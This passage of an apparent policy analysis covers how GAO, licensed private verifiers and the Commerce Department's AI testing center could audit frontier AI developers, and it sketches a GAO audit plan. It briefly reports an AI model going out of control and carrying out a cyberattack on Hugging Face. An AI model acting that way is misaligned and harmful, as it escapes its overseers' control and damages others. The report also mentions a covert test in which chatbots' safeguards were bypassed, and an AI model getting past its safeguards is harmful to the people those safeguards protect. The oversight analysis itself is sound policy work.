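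The test also could not show what the companies already knew. A developer might have found the same weakness before release and judged the risk acceptable, or its own testing might have missed it. These failures have different remedies, and an auditor would need the company's test reports and release decisions to tell them apart.

GAO could test only what the companies sold. An unreleased model may be more capable than anything on the market, and staff may use it with fewer safeguards than customers get. The developer may also use it to write code or run experiments inside the company. An outside tester has no access to such a model and can't check how well the company protects it from theft. Even if GAO had failed to get a plan from any of the four chatbots, it would have learned almost nothing about these risks.

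### GAO's other AI work

Most of GAO's other AI work is about federal agencies or relies on what companies choose to disclose. Its 2021 accountability framework gives agencies and their auditors questions and procedures on governance, data, performance and monitoring. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before, and *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) called on the White House budget office to address those gaps. In a 2024 review of commercial generative AI, GAO warned that users could get past a model's safeguards, as Biometric Update reported. Developers told GAO that they used experts to look for weaknesses in their models, and the covert test later gave GAO some evidence of its own about how well the safeguards worked. Two days after releasing that test,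 GAO published *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO-27-108458), which found that AI had made cyberattacks faster and more precise. In February 2026, for example, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The report offered policy options, such as expanding the environments in which defenders can test AI tools.

In March 2026 Representative August Pfluger, a Republican and senior member of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked GAO for a separate review of how malicious actors use AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

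## Who would examine AI developers under the 2026 proposals

A covert test can't give access to a developer's internal records or unreleased models. Under the main proposals of 2026, private auditors would examine both, and GAO would have only a small role. In most cases, the developers would hire the auditors themselves.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On July 23, the two sponsors and four other House members introduced a revised version of its frontier AI provisions, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan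 FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The new bill is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Any bill that has not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

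The July text sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
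| Large | Those that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit, join a public register and regularly report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for ongoing assessment |

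The top tier would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary therefore could not extend the rules to a small company that used better methods to train a dangerous model with less computing power.

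The yearly audit would test whether a developer had substantially followed its own safety framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but a developer that promised little beyond them could still pass by keeping its promises. The developer would choose and pay the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would have access to any records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer could require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises and copy nothing.

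An IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were good enough, including for models the developer used only internally. It would have access to unredacted records and would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or its use, initially for up to 45 days.

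The standard IVOs would apply would be hard to use. A developer would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the developer passes. An IVO that put the chance at 10 percent would calculate an expected harm of $100 billion and fail the developer. No established method can reliably tell a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe from a 10 percent chance. Read literally, the standard would also let a developer skip a cheap precaution whenever the model's expected benefits outweighed its risk without it.

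Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic only if it could lead to an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition excludes information that people could find in similar form without an AI model. GAO acknowledged that the information in its covert test was not new, so a developer could argue that failures of that kind were outside an IVO's job. An IVO could reply that the finished attack plan was not public, even if its parts were.

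A developer that broke the audit or verification rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company just above the top tier's threshold but less than 1 percent for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison.

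### What GAO could read under the bill

Section 7 of the bill would have GAO report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. GAO's first report would be due a year after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first license is issued to hire an IVO. GAO might therefore have to judge the independence of IVOs before any of them had a client.

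The bill would not give GAO any new right to records. But GAO can already see most records that a federal agency holds, so its access would depend on which records reached the Under Secretary. The answers in this table are inferences from the July text.

| Record | Could GAO see it? |
|---|---|
| IVOs' license applications, methods and funding disclosures | Yes, because the Under Secretary would collect them |
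| IVOs' assessment reports | Yes, because IVOs would send them to the Under Secretary |
| Developers' incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Yes, though officials might resist because the bill restricts who may see them |
| Unredacted yearly audits | Probably, but the text is inconsistent |
| Evidence behind an IVO's report | Only if the Under Secretary obtained copies |
| IVOs' internal emails and contracts with developers | Only if the Under Secretary collected them or the IVO cooperated |

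Two parts of section 4 are inconsistent about yearly audits. Section 4(c) has the developer send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit report and gives the Under Secretary access only to that version. But section 4(f)(2)(C) requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The audit report is one of those publications, so the Under Secretary should receive the full version. A developer could argue that the specific rule on audits overrides the general rule on redactions. The dispute would matter most for large developers below the top tier, because they would have no IVO reports to supply the redacted information.

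The bill also exempts IVO reports from Freedom of Information Act requests. That exemption would not keep them from GAO, because it does not mention the Comptroller General.

The Canary Institute criticized the bill for giving the regulator no power to subpoena or demand documents. This criticism is largely right for the two lower tiers, where officials would mostly see what developers chose to put in their reports, but it is overstated for the top tier. There, the Under Secretary could ask for an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials, and could order an extra assessment at any time. However, refusing to hand over those materials is not listed among the violations that carry fines, so the Attorney General would have to seek a court order.

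The Commerce Department's inspector general might be able to see more than GAO, because licensing IVOs would be a department program and the inspector general could subpoena records about it. If the office were auditing whether Commerce had enforced its conflict-of-interest rules, a subpoena for an IVO's contract with a developer would have a good chance of being upheld in court.

### The White House Accord

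The FRONTIER Act is not law, so the nearest thing to a national audit requirement is a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models. AI executives signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before they know the standards, and some may choose a firm with the wrong skills.

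The Accord covers more companies than the top tier of the FRONTIER Act probably would, and it starts sooner. But its commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks one risks mainly bad publicity and the president's displeasure. GAO would also have trouble auditing the Accord. If the auditors report only to the companies, GAO would have no agency records to request. The White House could also repeat Vice President Cheney's argument that GAO may not evaluate work that rests on a presidential decision rather than a statute.

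### Audit rules in three states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, but only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes this as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. An earlier version would also have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

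The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets. The July bill has no end date. The discussion draft would have overridden a wider range of state laws, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

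This could leave a period with no compulsory audits. The limit on state laws would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the first federal audits would be due up to a year later. Illinois might argue that its audit rule could continue because an existing obligation is not "new," although the sponsors plainly intended otherwise. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state audit rules in force until the federal ones begin.

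The FRONTIER Act includes a confidential channel that any member of the public, including an employee, can use to report safety incidents. ARI, an advocacy group, nevertheless argued in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Unlike the June draft, the bill does not protect employees who use the channel from being fired, which is a serious gap for an auditor.

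### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A developer can also let outsiders examine its work when no law requires it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

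Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate from public information. METR also criticized its host, concluding in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's work may not have been the reason.

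Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. Other researchers therefore can't check how METR reached its main estimate. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors. But a company could raise the same concern about almost any evidence of rapid progress.

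Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO making the same assessment would have sent its full report to the Under Secretary, and GAO could have read it there. The developer could have redacted the public version, but the Under Secretary could have overruled excessive redactions. The bill would also cover a company that expected an embarrassing result, whereas METR can assess a company only by invitation.

### Private verifier, regulator or GAO?

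The table compares an IVO, the Under Secretary and GAO as the FRONTIER Act would arrange them.

| Question | IVO | Under Secretary | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it see? | The developer's records, staff and systems | Reports, plus the evidence behind IVO reports on request | The Under Secretary's files |
| How good is its technical expertise? | Potentially high, because it can pay market salaries | Uncertain, because the bill provides no funding for staff | Strong in auditing but limited in frontier AI |
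| Who pays? | Probably the developer | Taxpayers, with some fees from developers | Taxpayers |
| What threatens its independence? | Fear of losing a client | Pressure from the Secretary or president | Pressure on its budget and leadership |
| What stays secret? | Trade secrets and security details in its reports | IVO reports, apart from their public versions | Whatever the agency must protect, though Congress may see it |
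| What can it compel? | Nothing itself, but developers that refuse access risk fines | New assessments, with suspension orders from the Secretary | Agency records, through a lawsuit |

IVOs have the advantage over GAO in speed and skill. GAO's latest review of pathogen research took two years, while an IVO would report every six months and could hire people who had recently trained frontier models. But those people may hope to return to the companies they assess, and the IVO would depend on very few customers.

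An IVO could have a strong incentive to be lenient. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has two clients and expects $50 million in future profit from each. A harsh report that makes one client 20 percentage points more likely to leave would cost the IVO $10 million on average. If a lenient report led to the IVO losing its license, it would lose the whole $100 million. The IVO would therefore expect to make more money by being lenient unless the chance of losing its license was above 10 percent.

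An experiment in India suggests that auditors report less truthfully when the companies they audit choose and pay them, and that regulators can reduce this problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. Checking an AI auditor would also be harder, because nobody can take a second reading of catastrophic risk as they can of pollution.

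The FRONTIER Act has some protections for the independence of IVOs. They would have to disclose their funding and prove their independence to get a license. An IVO would lose its license if it failed to report that a developer it had approved had inadequate safeguards. But the ban on fees that depend on the findings applies only to the yearly audit, so the Under Secretary would have to extend it to IVOs by regulation. The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms might take the work otherwise, but victims of a careless assessment would usually have no claim against the IVO. Assigning IVOs to developers and paying them from a common fund would do more to protect their independence.

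In principle, a regulator is the strongest of the three, because it could compare all the leading developers and order changes. But the Canary Institute points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. Commerce also exists largely to promote American business, which creates a conflict similar to the one that led Congress to create the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Under Secretary might also lack technical staff. The June draft would have written Commerce's AI testing center into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill does not mention the center, so the Under Secretary might have to rely on the IVOs' judgment, with nobody in government able to tell whether their reports were careful.

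GAO would be the least dependent on the industry because it doesn't take developers' money or promote their products. But it could not inspect the companies internally or require them to change anything. It is much better suited to auditing the regulator than to assessing the models itself. It could check whether the regulator licensed the right IVOs, read their reports and acted on them.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required annual audits of AI developers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Companies have at least three reasonable complaints about such rules. Accepted standards for auditing AI safety barely exist, so two competent auditors might disagree about the same company. Preparing for an audit also takes time from the safety staff whose work the auditor wants to check. Finally, sharing security reports with auditors increases the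 number of people who could leak them.

The cost of the audit itself is a weaker objection. If an IVO charged $20 million a year, another invented figure, that would be about 0.6 percent of average annual AI spending for a developer at the bottom of the top tier. The lack of standards is a better reason to publish a common method early than to wait, because auditors are unlikely to agree on one before they have audited anyone. The risk of leaks is the most serious objection. Reading the most sensitive records on the developer's premises would reduce that risk, but would leave fewer records in the regulator's files for GAO to check.

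### Are the government's auditors independent and well staffed?

GAO still has only an acting head. President Trump's nominee for the post comes from the White House budget office, whose decisions GAO often reviews. If the Senate confirms him, his long term in office and protection from dismissal might make him more independent than his critics expect.

In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget from about $812 million to about $415 million, but the law Congress passed that November kept it at about $812 million. The proposal still showed that members of Congress who dislike GAO's findings can threaten most of its work at once. In May 2025 GAO refused to let the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, place staff there, saying that GAO belongs to the legislative branch.

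GAO has more technical staff than it did when it began auditing laboratories. It created a science and technology team in 2019, which grew to more than 100 people within a few years. The team also covers energy, medicine, space and other fields, and GAO can't match the pay of a frontier developer. It can consult outside experts, as it did when it brought together 18 of them to discuss the Federal Select Agent Program. Many of the best-informed AI experts work for the developers or own shares in them, so GAO would have to choose a panel carefully.

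Inspectors general have less protection from dismissal. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons required by law. They included the inspectors general for HHS and Agriculture, whose offices had audited laboratories, and for Defense, which buys frontier AI. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate them, partly because the president could dismiss them again after giving proper notice.

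The Commerce inspector general could therefore have the best legal access to an IVO's files but little protection against a president who wanted to stop the audit. GAO's head would be much harder to remove but would have to work from the files Commerce had chosen to collect. A committee that wanted a reliable check on the new system could ask both offices to examine it. The inspector general would obtain the IVOs' records, and GAO would judge how Commerce had used them.

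## Planning a GAO audit of frontier AI oversight, step by step

In December 2026, Congress could ask GAO to audit federal oversight of frontier AI without passing a new law. The best main subject would be the Commerce Department's AI testing center, because it is a government program whose files contain evidence about the companies. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Until recently, the center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the new name uses "Super Intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI.

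### The request

The request should focus on how federal agencies oversee frontier AI. GAO would probably decline a request to assess whether OpenAI's models are safe, because it evaluates government programs. The center qualifies for an audit even though no statute establishes it by name, because it belongs to an agency that Congress created and spends money that Congress appropriated. The White House Accord would be a riskier main subject because it rests on a presidential decision, not a statute.

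A request could contain three questions:

A GAO audit of frontier AI oversight could address three questions. First, what do federal agencies know about the number of frontier AI developers, large training runs, models used only inside companies, and serious incidents? Second, how well does the Commerce Department's AI testing center examine frontier models and follow up on the weaknesses it finds? Third, what do agencies not know about models used only inside companies, and what would they need in order to find out?

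The chair and ranking member of the House science committee, which oversees NIST, would be good people to sign the request. Both parties have shown an interest in the center's work, since the committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The ranking member could sign alone, which might be quicker, but under section 717 of the U.S. Code GAO "shall" evaluate a program when a committee with jurisdiction requests it. A request from the whole committee would also help GAO in court if an agency withheld records.

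The committee could send the letter now or wait for the new Congress in January 2027. Sending it now would alert Commerce to preserve records while the center's leadership is changing. Waiting would let the members who will hold hearings on the report choose the questions it answers. If leaders of both parties signed a letter sent now, a new chair would be less likely to lose interest.

Section 717 also requires GAO to help committees, on request, develop ways to measure a program's performance, including what agencies should report and how often. The science committee could use that help to improve its bill during the audit.

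GAO may decline or narrow a badly framed request. A vague question could be worse, because GAO might accept it and spend a year describing what agencies do without judging whether any of it works.

### What to count

AI has no exact equivalent of a laboratory, so GAO would need several counts.

| What to count | Who has at least some of the figures | What federal agencies probably lack |
|---|---|---|
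| Developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | The center, for companies it has agreements with | A complete list |
| Training runs above that threshold | The developers | A current list |
| Models used only inside a company | The developers | Any total |
| Serious incidents | The developers, the FTC for the two companies it is investigating, and state offices | A national total |

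The third column is a prediction that GAO would have to test. It could ask Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the Treasury and the FTC the same questions about keeping count that it once asked 12 agencies about laboratories. Commerce may have some old figures because a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above the same threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

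The U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of June 2026 adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training run, so a model could cross the threshold months after its release. One training run can also lead to several products. GAO should therefore count training runs and products separately.

Incidents are harder to count. The draft lists three kinds: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a failure of its safeguards, and a loss of control over it. Read literally, the second kind includes every time a user gets past a safeguard. GAO's own covert test would have added at least four incidents. GAO should report each kind separately, because a single total would hide the rare cases of lost control among thousands of minor failures.

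GAO could also follow one known case through the government. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI software company, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. GAO could ask each agency when it learned of the attack and from whom. If an agency first learned of it from the news, it either had no reporting channel or had one that did not work.

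Comparing agencies' lists would give a rough idea of how many incidents none of them knows about. If one agency knows of *a* incidents, another knows of *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. In a hypothetical example, if lists of 12 and 10 incidents shared four, the agencies would know of 18 different incidents, but the estimated total would be 30. The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Large incidents probably appear on both lists, so the real total would probably be higher than the estimate.

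GAO could test its definitions by having two auditors count separately from the same files. If their totals differed, GAO would need to refine the definitions before publishing anything.

### Applying the five elements to the center

GAO would first need to decide what it can fairly expect of the center. NIST calls the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and Commerce could reasonably say that the center does research with companies and oversees nobody. Before collecting evidence, GAO should discuss the five elements of effective oversight with Commerce and outside experts, as it did when it audited oversight of select agents. If Commerce says the center is not an overseer, GAO should ask which agency is and report the answer.

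The center is only partly independent. It owns no frontier models, so it avoids the conflict of interest CDC had in overseeing its own laboratories. But it depends on companies that can stop cooperating. One of its published tasks is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which gives it a reason to avoid findings that foreign regulators could use.

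It is also unclear who directs the center. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as reporting directly to the NIST director. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Some critics fear that politics could change the center's findings, while others think the move could bring it more money and attention. GAO could test whether politics changes the findings by comparing drafts of the center's reports from before and after any White House review and asking who made each change.

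The center is better able to review models than its legal powers suggest. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, which let testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. But every agreement is voluntary. GAO should compare the evaluations with the leading developers' releases to see which models the center missed, how many days it had to test each model before release, and whether the company then sold the version the center had tested.

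A June 2026 executive order created a classified process, run by the National Security Agency (NSA), to identify "covered frontier models" by their hacking ability, but disclaimed any power to license them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order did not make testing compulsory. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives August 1, 2026 as the deadline for the process and the threshold. GAO could easily check whether the agencies met that deadline.

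The center's technical expertise depends on its budget, which is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to expand the center, puts its fiscal year 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year, and that a version able to do all its assigned work would need $84 million. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for the center, but in late September 2026 none of its six teams was hiring.

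Small budgets don't prove that the tests are bad, so GAO could ask outside experts to repeat a few of the center's evaluations from its records and see whether they get the same results.

The center has become less transparent. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about press reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing them. Yet NIST's website lists the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the first press report of the order. The center may therefore have stopped publishing later, or may at first have stopped publishing only about American models. GAO should request the order and a list of finished but unpublished reports. Some secrecy may be justified, since a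 report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker.

The center has no enforcement authority. NIST says that its agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements," and GAO could check how often that happens. The House Science Committee's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year for the center. According to the committee's record, members added a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Developers would mostly use such systems internally, so the center would need information that it now gets only if companies volunteer it.

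### Writing a finding

Under the government's auditing standards, a full finding has four parts: the criteria (what should happen), the condition (what does happen), the cause (why the two differ), and the effect (the actual or potential harm). This sample uses invented facts about the center, but its criteria come from the federal internal control standards that GAO applied in its 2026 review of HHS.

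| Part | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Management should design activities that respond to risks and should document them clearly. |
| Condition | The center found serious weaknesses in 12 models but had a record of the developer's response for only five. |
| Cause | The center has no procedure for asking developers what they did about a weakness. |
| Effect | The center cannot tell agencies that use the other seven models whether the weaknesses remain. |

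Auditors are most likely to get the cause wrong. Suppose the center had asked three of the seven developers for a response and none had answered. The missing procedure would then be only part of the problem, and adding one might change little. The better explanation would be that developers have no duty to respond, which only new agreements or a new law could fix. GAO should therefore check whether the problem also occurred in cases where the supposed cause was absent.

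### Collecting the evidence

GAO should start with the center's files, because it has a legal right to them. The files should include the agreements, test results, drafts and emails with developers. Section 716 also requires agencies to give GAO information about their duties, powers, activities and organization, so GAO can ask Commerce who now directs the center.

The center's promise of confidentiality to a developer does not by itself prevent GAO from suing for the records. But the center may have agreed to return or destroy a developer's material after a test. GAO should raise this at the entrance conference and ask Commerce to keep everything until the audit ends.

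GAO's access to the NSA's files is less certain. If the president designated the NSA's AI testing as foreign intelligence activity, GAO could not sue for the records. GAO should ask for them, but its conclusions about the center should not depend on getting them.

The Accord could produce more records. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have set January dates for board reviews and control standards. In November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. GAO should ask whether any agency will receive the outside auditors' reports.

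After reading the agency files, GAO could ask developers for interviews and site visits. It would know what the center had told each company, so it could ask what the company changed and request proof. All four companies in the covert test agreed to interviews, so many developers would probably take part. But the companies with the most to hide could refuse, or show GAO only their best work.

A written access agreement would be stronger. If Anthropic agreed in writing to show GAO ten named test reports and then refused, GAO could subpoena them. A company might argue that it was free to withdraw its consent, so the agreement should cover:

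- the records GAO may see and the employees it may interview
- the date until which the company's consent lasts and it must keep the records
- where auditors may read the records and what notes they may take
- what GAO will do if a committee of Congress asks for the material

The last point could help avoid a dispute like the one over Merck's cost data.

Some companies will refuse to sign because the agreement is enforceable. GAO could then accept an informal visit and disclose in its report that the visit was informal. To check whether it has relied too much on a company's cooperation, GAO could set aside everything the company told it and see whether the remaining evidence supports the finding. If it doesn't, GAO should present the material as the company's account, not as a finding.

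### Protecting secrets

GAO's confidentiality duty under section 716(e) depends on the rules of the agency that supplied the record. A record that comes directly from a company has no supplying agency, so the access agreement would need to set the confidentiality rules.

If GAO read the company's most sensitive material on site, its evidence would be harder to check later. Government auditing standards require sufficient, appropriate evidence, and one auditor's memory would be weak support for a serious finding. Two auditors could read each document and sign the same notes. The company could also keep a sealed copy and give GAO its cryptographic hash, a short code GAO could use to detect any later change to the file.

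New technical methods may reduce how much each side has to reveal. The center is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while protecting private information, according to *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026). These methods could help test models, but an auditor would still have to read emails and meeting minutes to learn why a company ignored a warning.

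On sensitive subjects, GAO often writes a restricted report for Congress and the agency, and a public version without the dangerous details. In this audit, the restricted report could name each model and describe its weakness, while the public version could give the number of weaknesses and how long each went without a response. The agency under audit usually helps decide what is too sensitive to publish, so it may try to remove facts that are merely embarrassing. The public version should keep enough detail for readers to tell whether the center did its job.

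### How long it should take

GAO's latest review of HHS ran from January 2024 to January 2026, and its project data stopped at 2024. In those two years, Anthropic released models under six version numbers (Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.1 and 4.5), or 13 models counting each size and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately. If GAO had spent the same period auditing the newest Claude model available at the start, Anthropic would have released six newer versions by the time the report came out.

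The center's leadership also changes quickly. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

GAO could reduce the problem by auditing the center's process for testing models and following up. A process may last through several generations of models, though a well-run process can still use the wrong tests. Short interim reports would give Congress facts sooner, as GAO's 2014 testimony on CDC did, but would leave GAO less time to check them. A law requiring regular reports would spare Congress a new request each time and let GAO keep an experienced team, but would also commit staff to the subject in years when little had changed.

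The best plan is probably a one-year audit of the process, with early testimony on the counts. Congress could add a permanent mandate if the first report proved useful.

| Months | Work | What Congress gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Survey agencies, agree on criteria, secure records | Testimony on what agencies can and cannot count |
| 4–7 | Follow each of the center's evaluations from the first test to the developer's response | A briefing on unanswered weaknesses |
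| 8–9 | Visit companies and write the draft | Nothing yet |
| 10–12 | Get comments and remove sensitive details | Restricted and public reports |
| Every six months afterward | Check new evaluations | A short update |

This is half the time GAO spent reviewing HHS, but the job is smaller. By May 2026 the center had finished a little over 40 evaluations, so GAO could probably examine all of them rather than a sample. Before publishing, it should check the newest few again, because the finding would be out of date if the center had started following up in the meantime.

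### Recommendations someone can carry out

GAO should address each recommendation to someone with the power to act on it. The Secretary of Commerce formally controls the center and would have to respond to GAO in writing. If the audit found that White House officials were actually running the center, GAO should address recommendations to them as well. The president's new AI task force, described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, is a possible recipient because its work covers several agencies, but GAO would first need to know whether it can give Commerce orders. Only Congress can give the center a legal right to companies' records, so GAO should put that proposal to Congress.

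Each recommendation should also have a date and a test that a new document alone can't pass. "Commerce should strengthen its follow-up" has neither. If the audit ended in early 2028, the sample finding could lead to this one:

> By June 30, 2028, the Secretary of Commerce should ensure that, within 30 days of reporting a serious weakness to a developer, the center asks what the developer has done about it and, if the developer does not answer, tells the agencies using the model.

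GAO would close the recommendation only after seeing the center's records for every serious weakness the center reported over the following six months. A written procedure, a hotline or a working group would not be enough. If Commerce replied that it could not make developers answer, it would have misread the recommendation, which only requires the center to ask them and warn the agencies. If Commerce replied that the White House now decided what the center could tell other agencies, GAO would have sent the recommendation to the wrong office.
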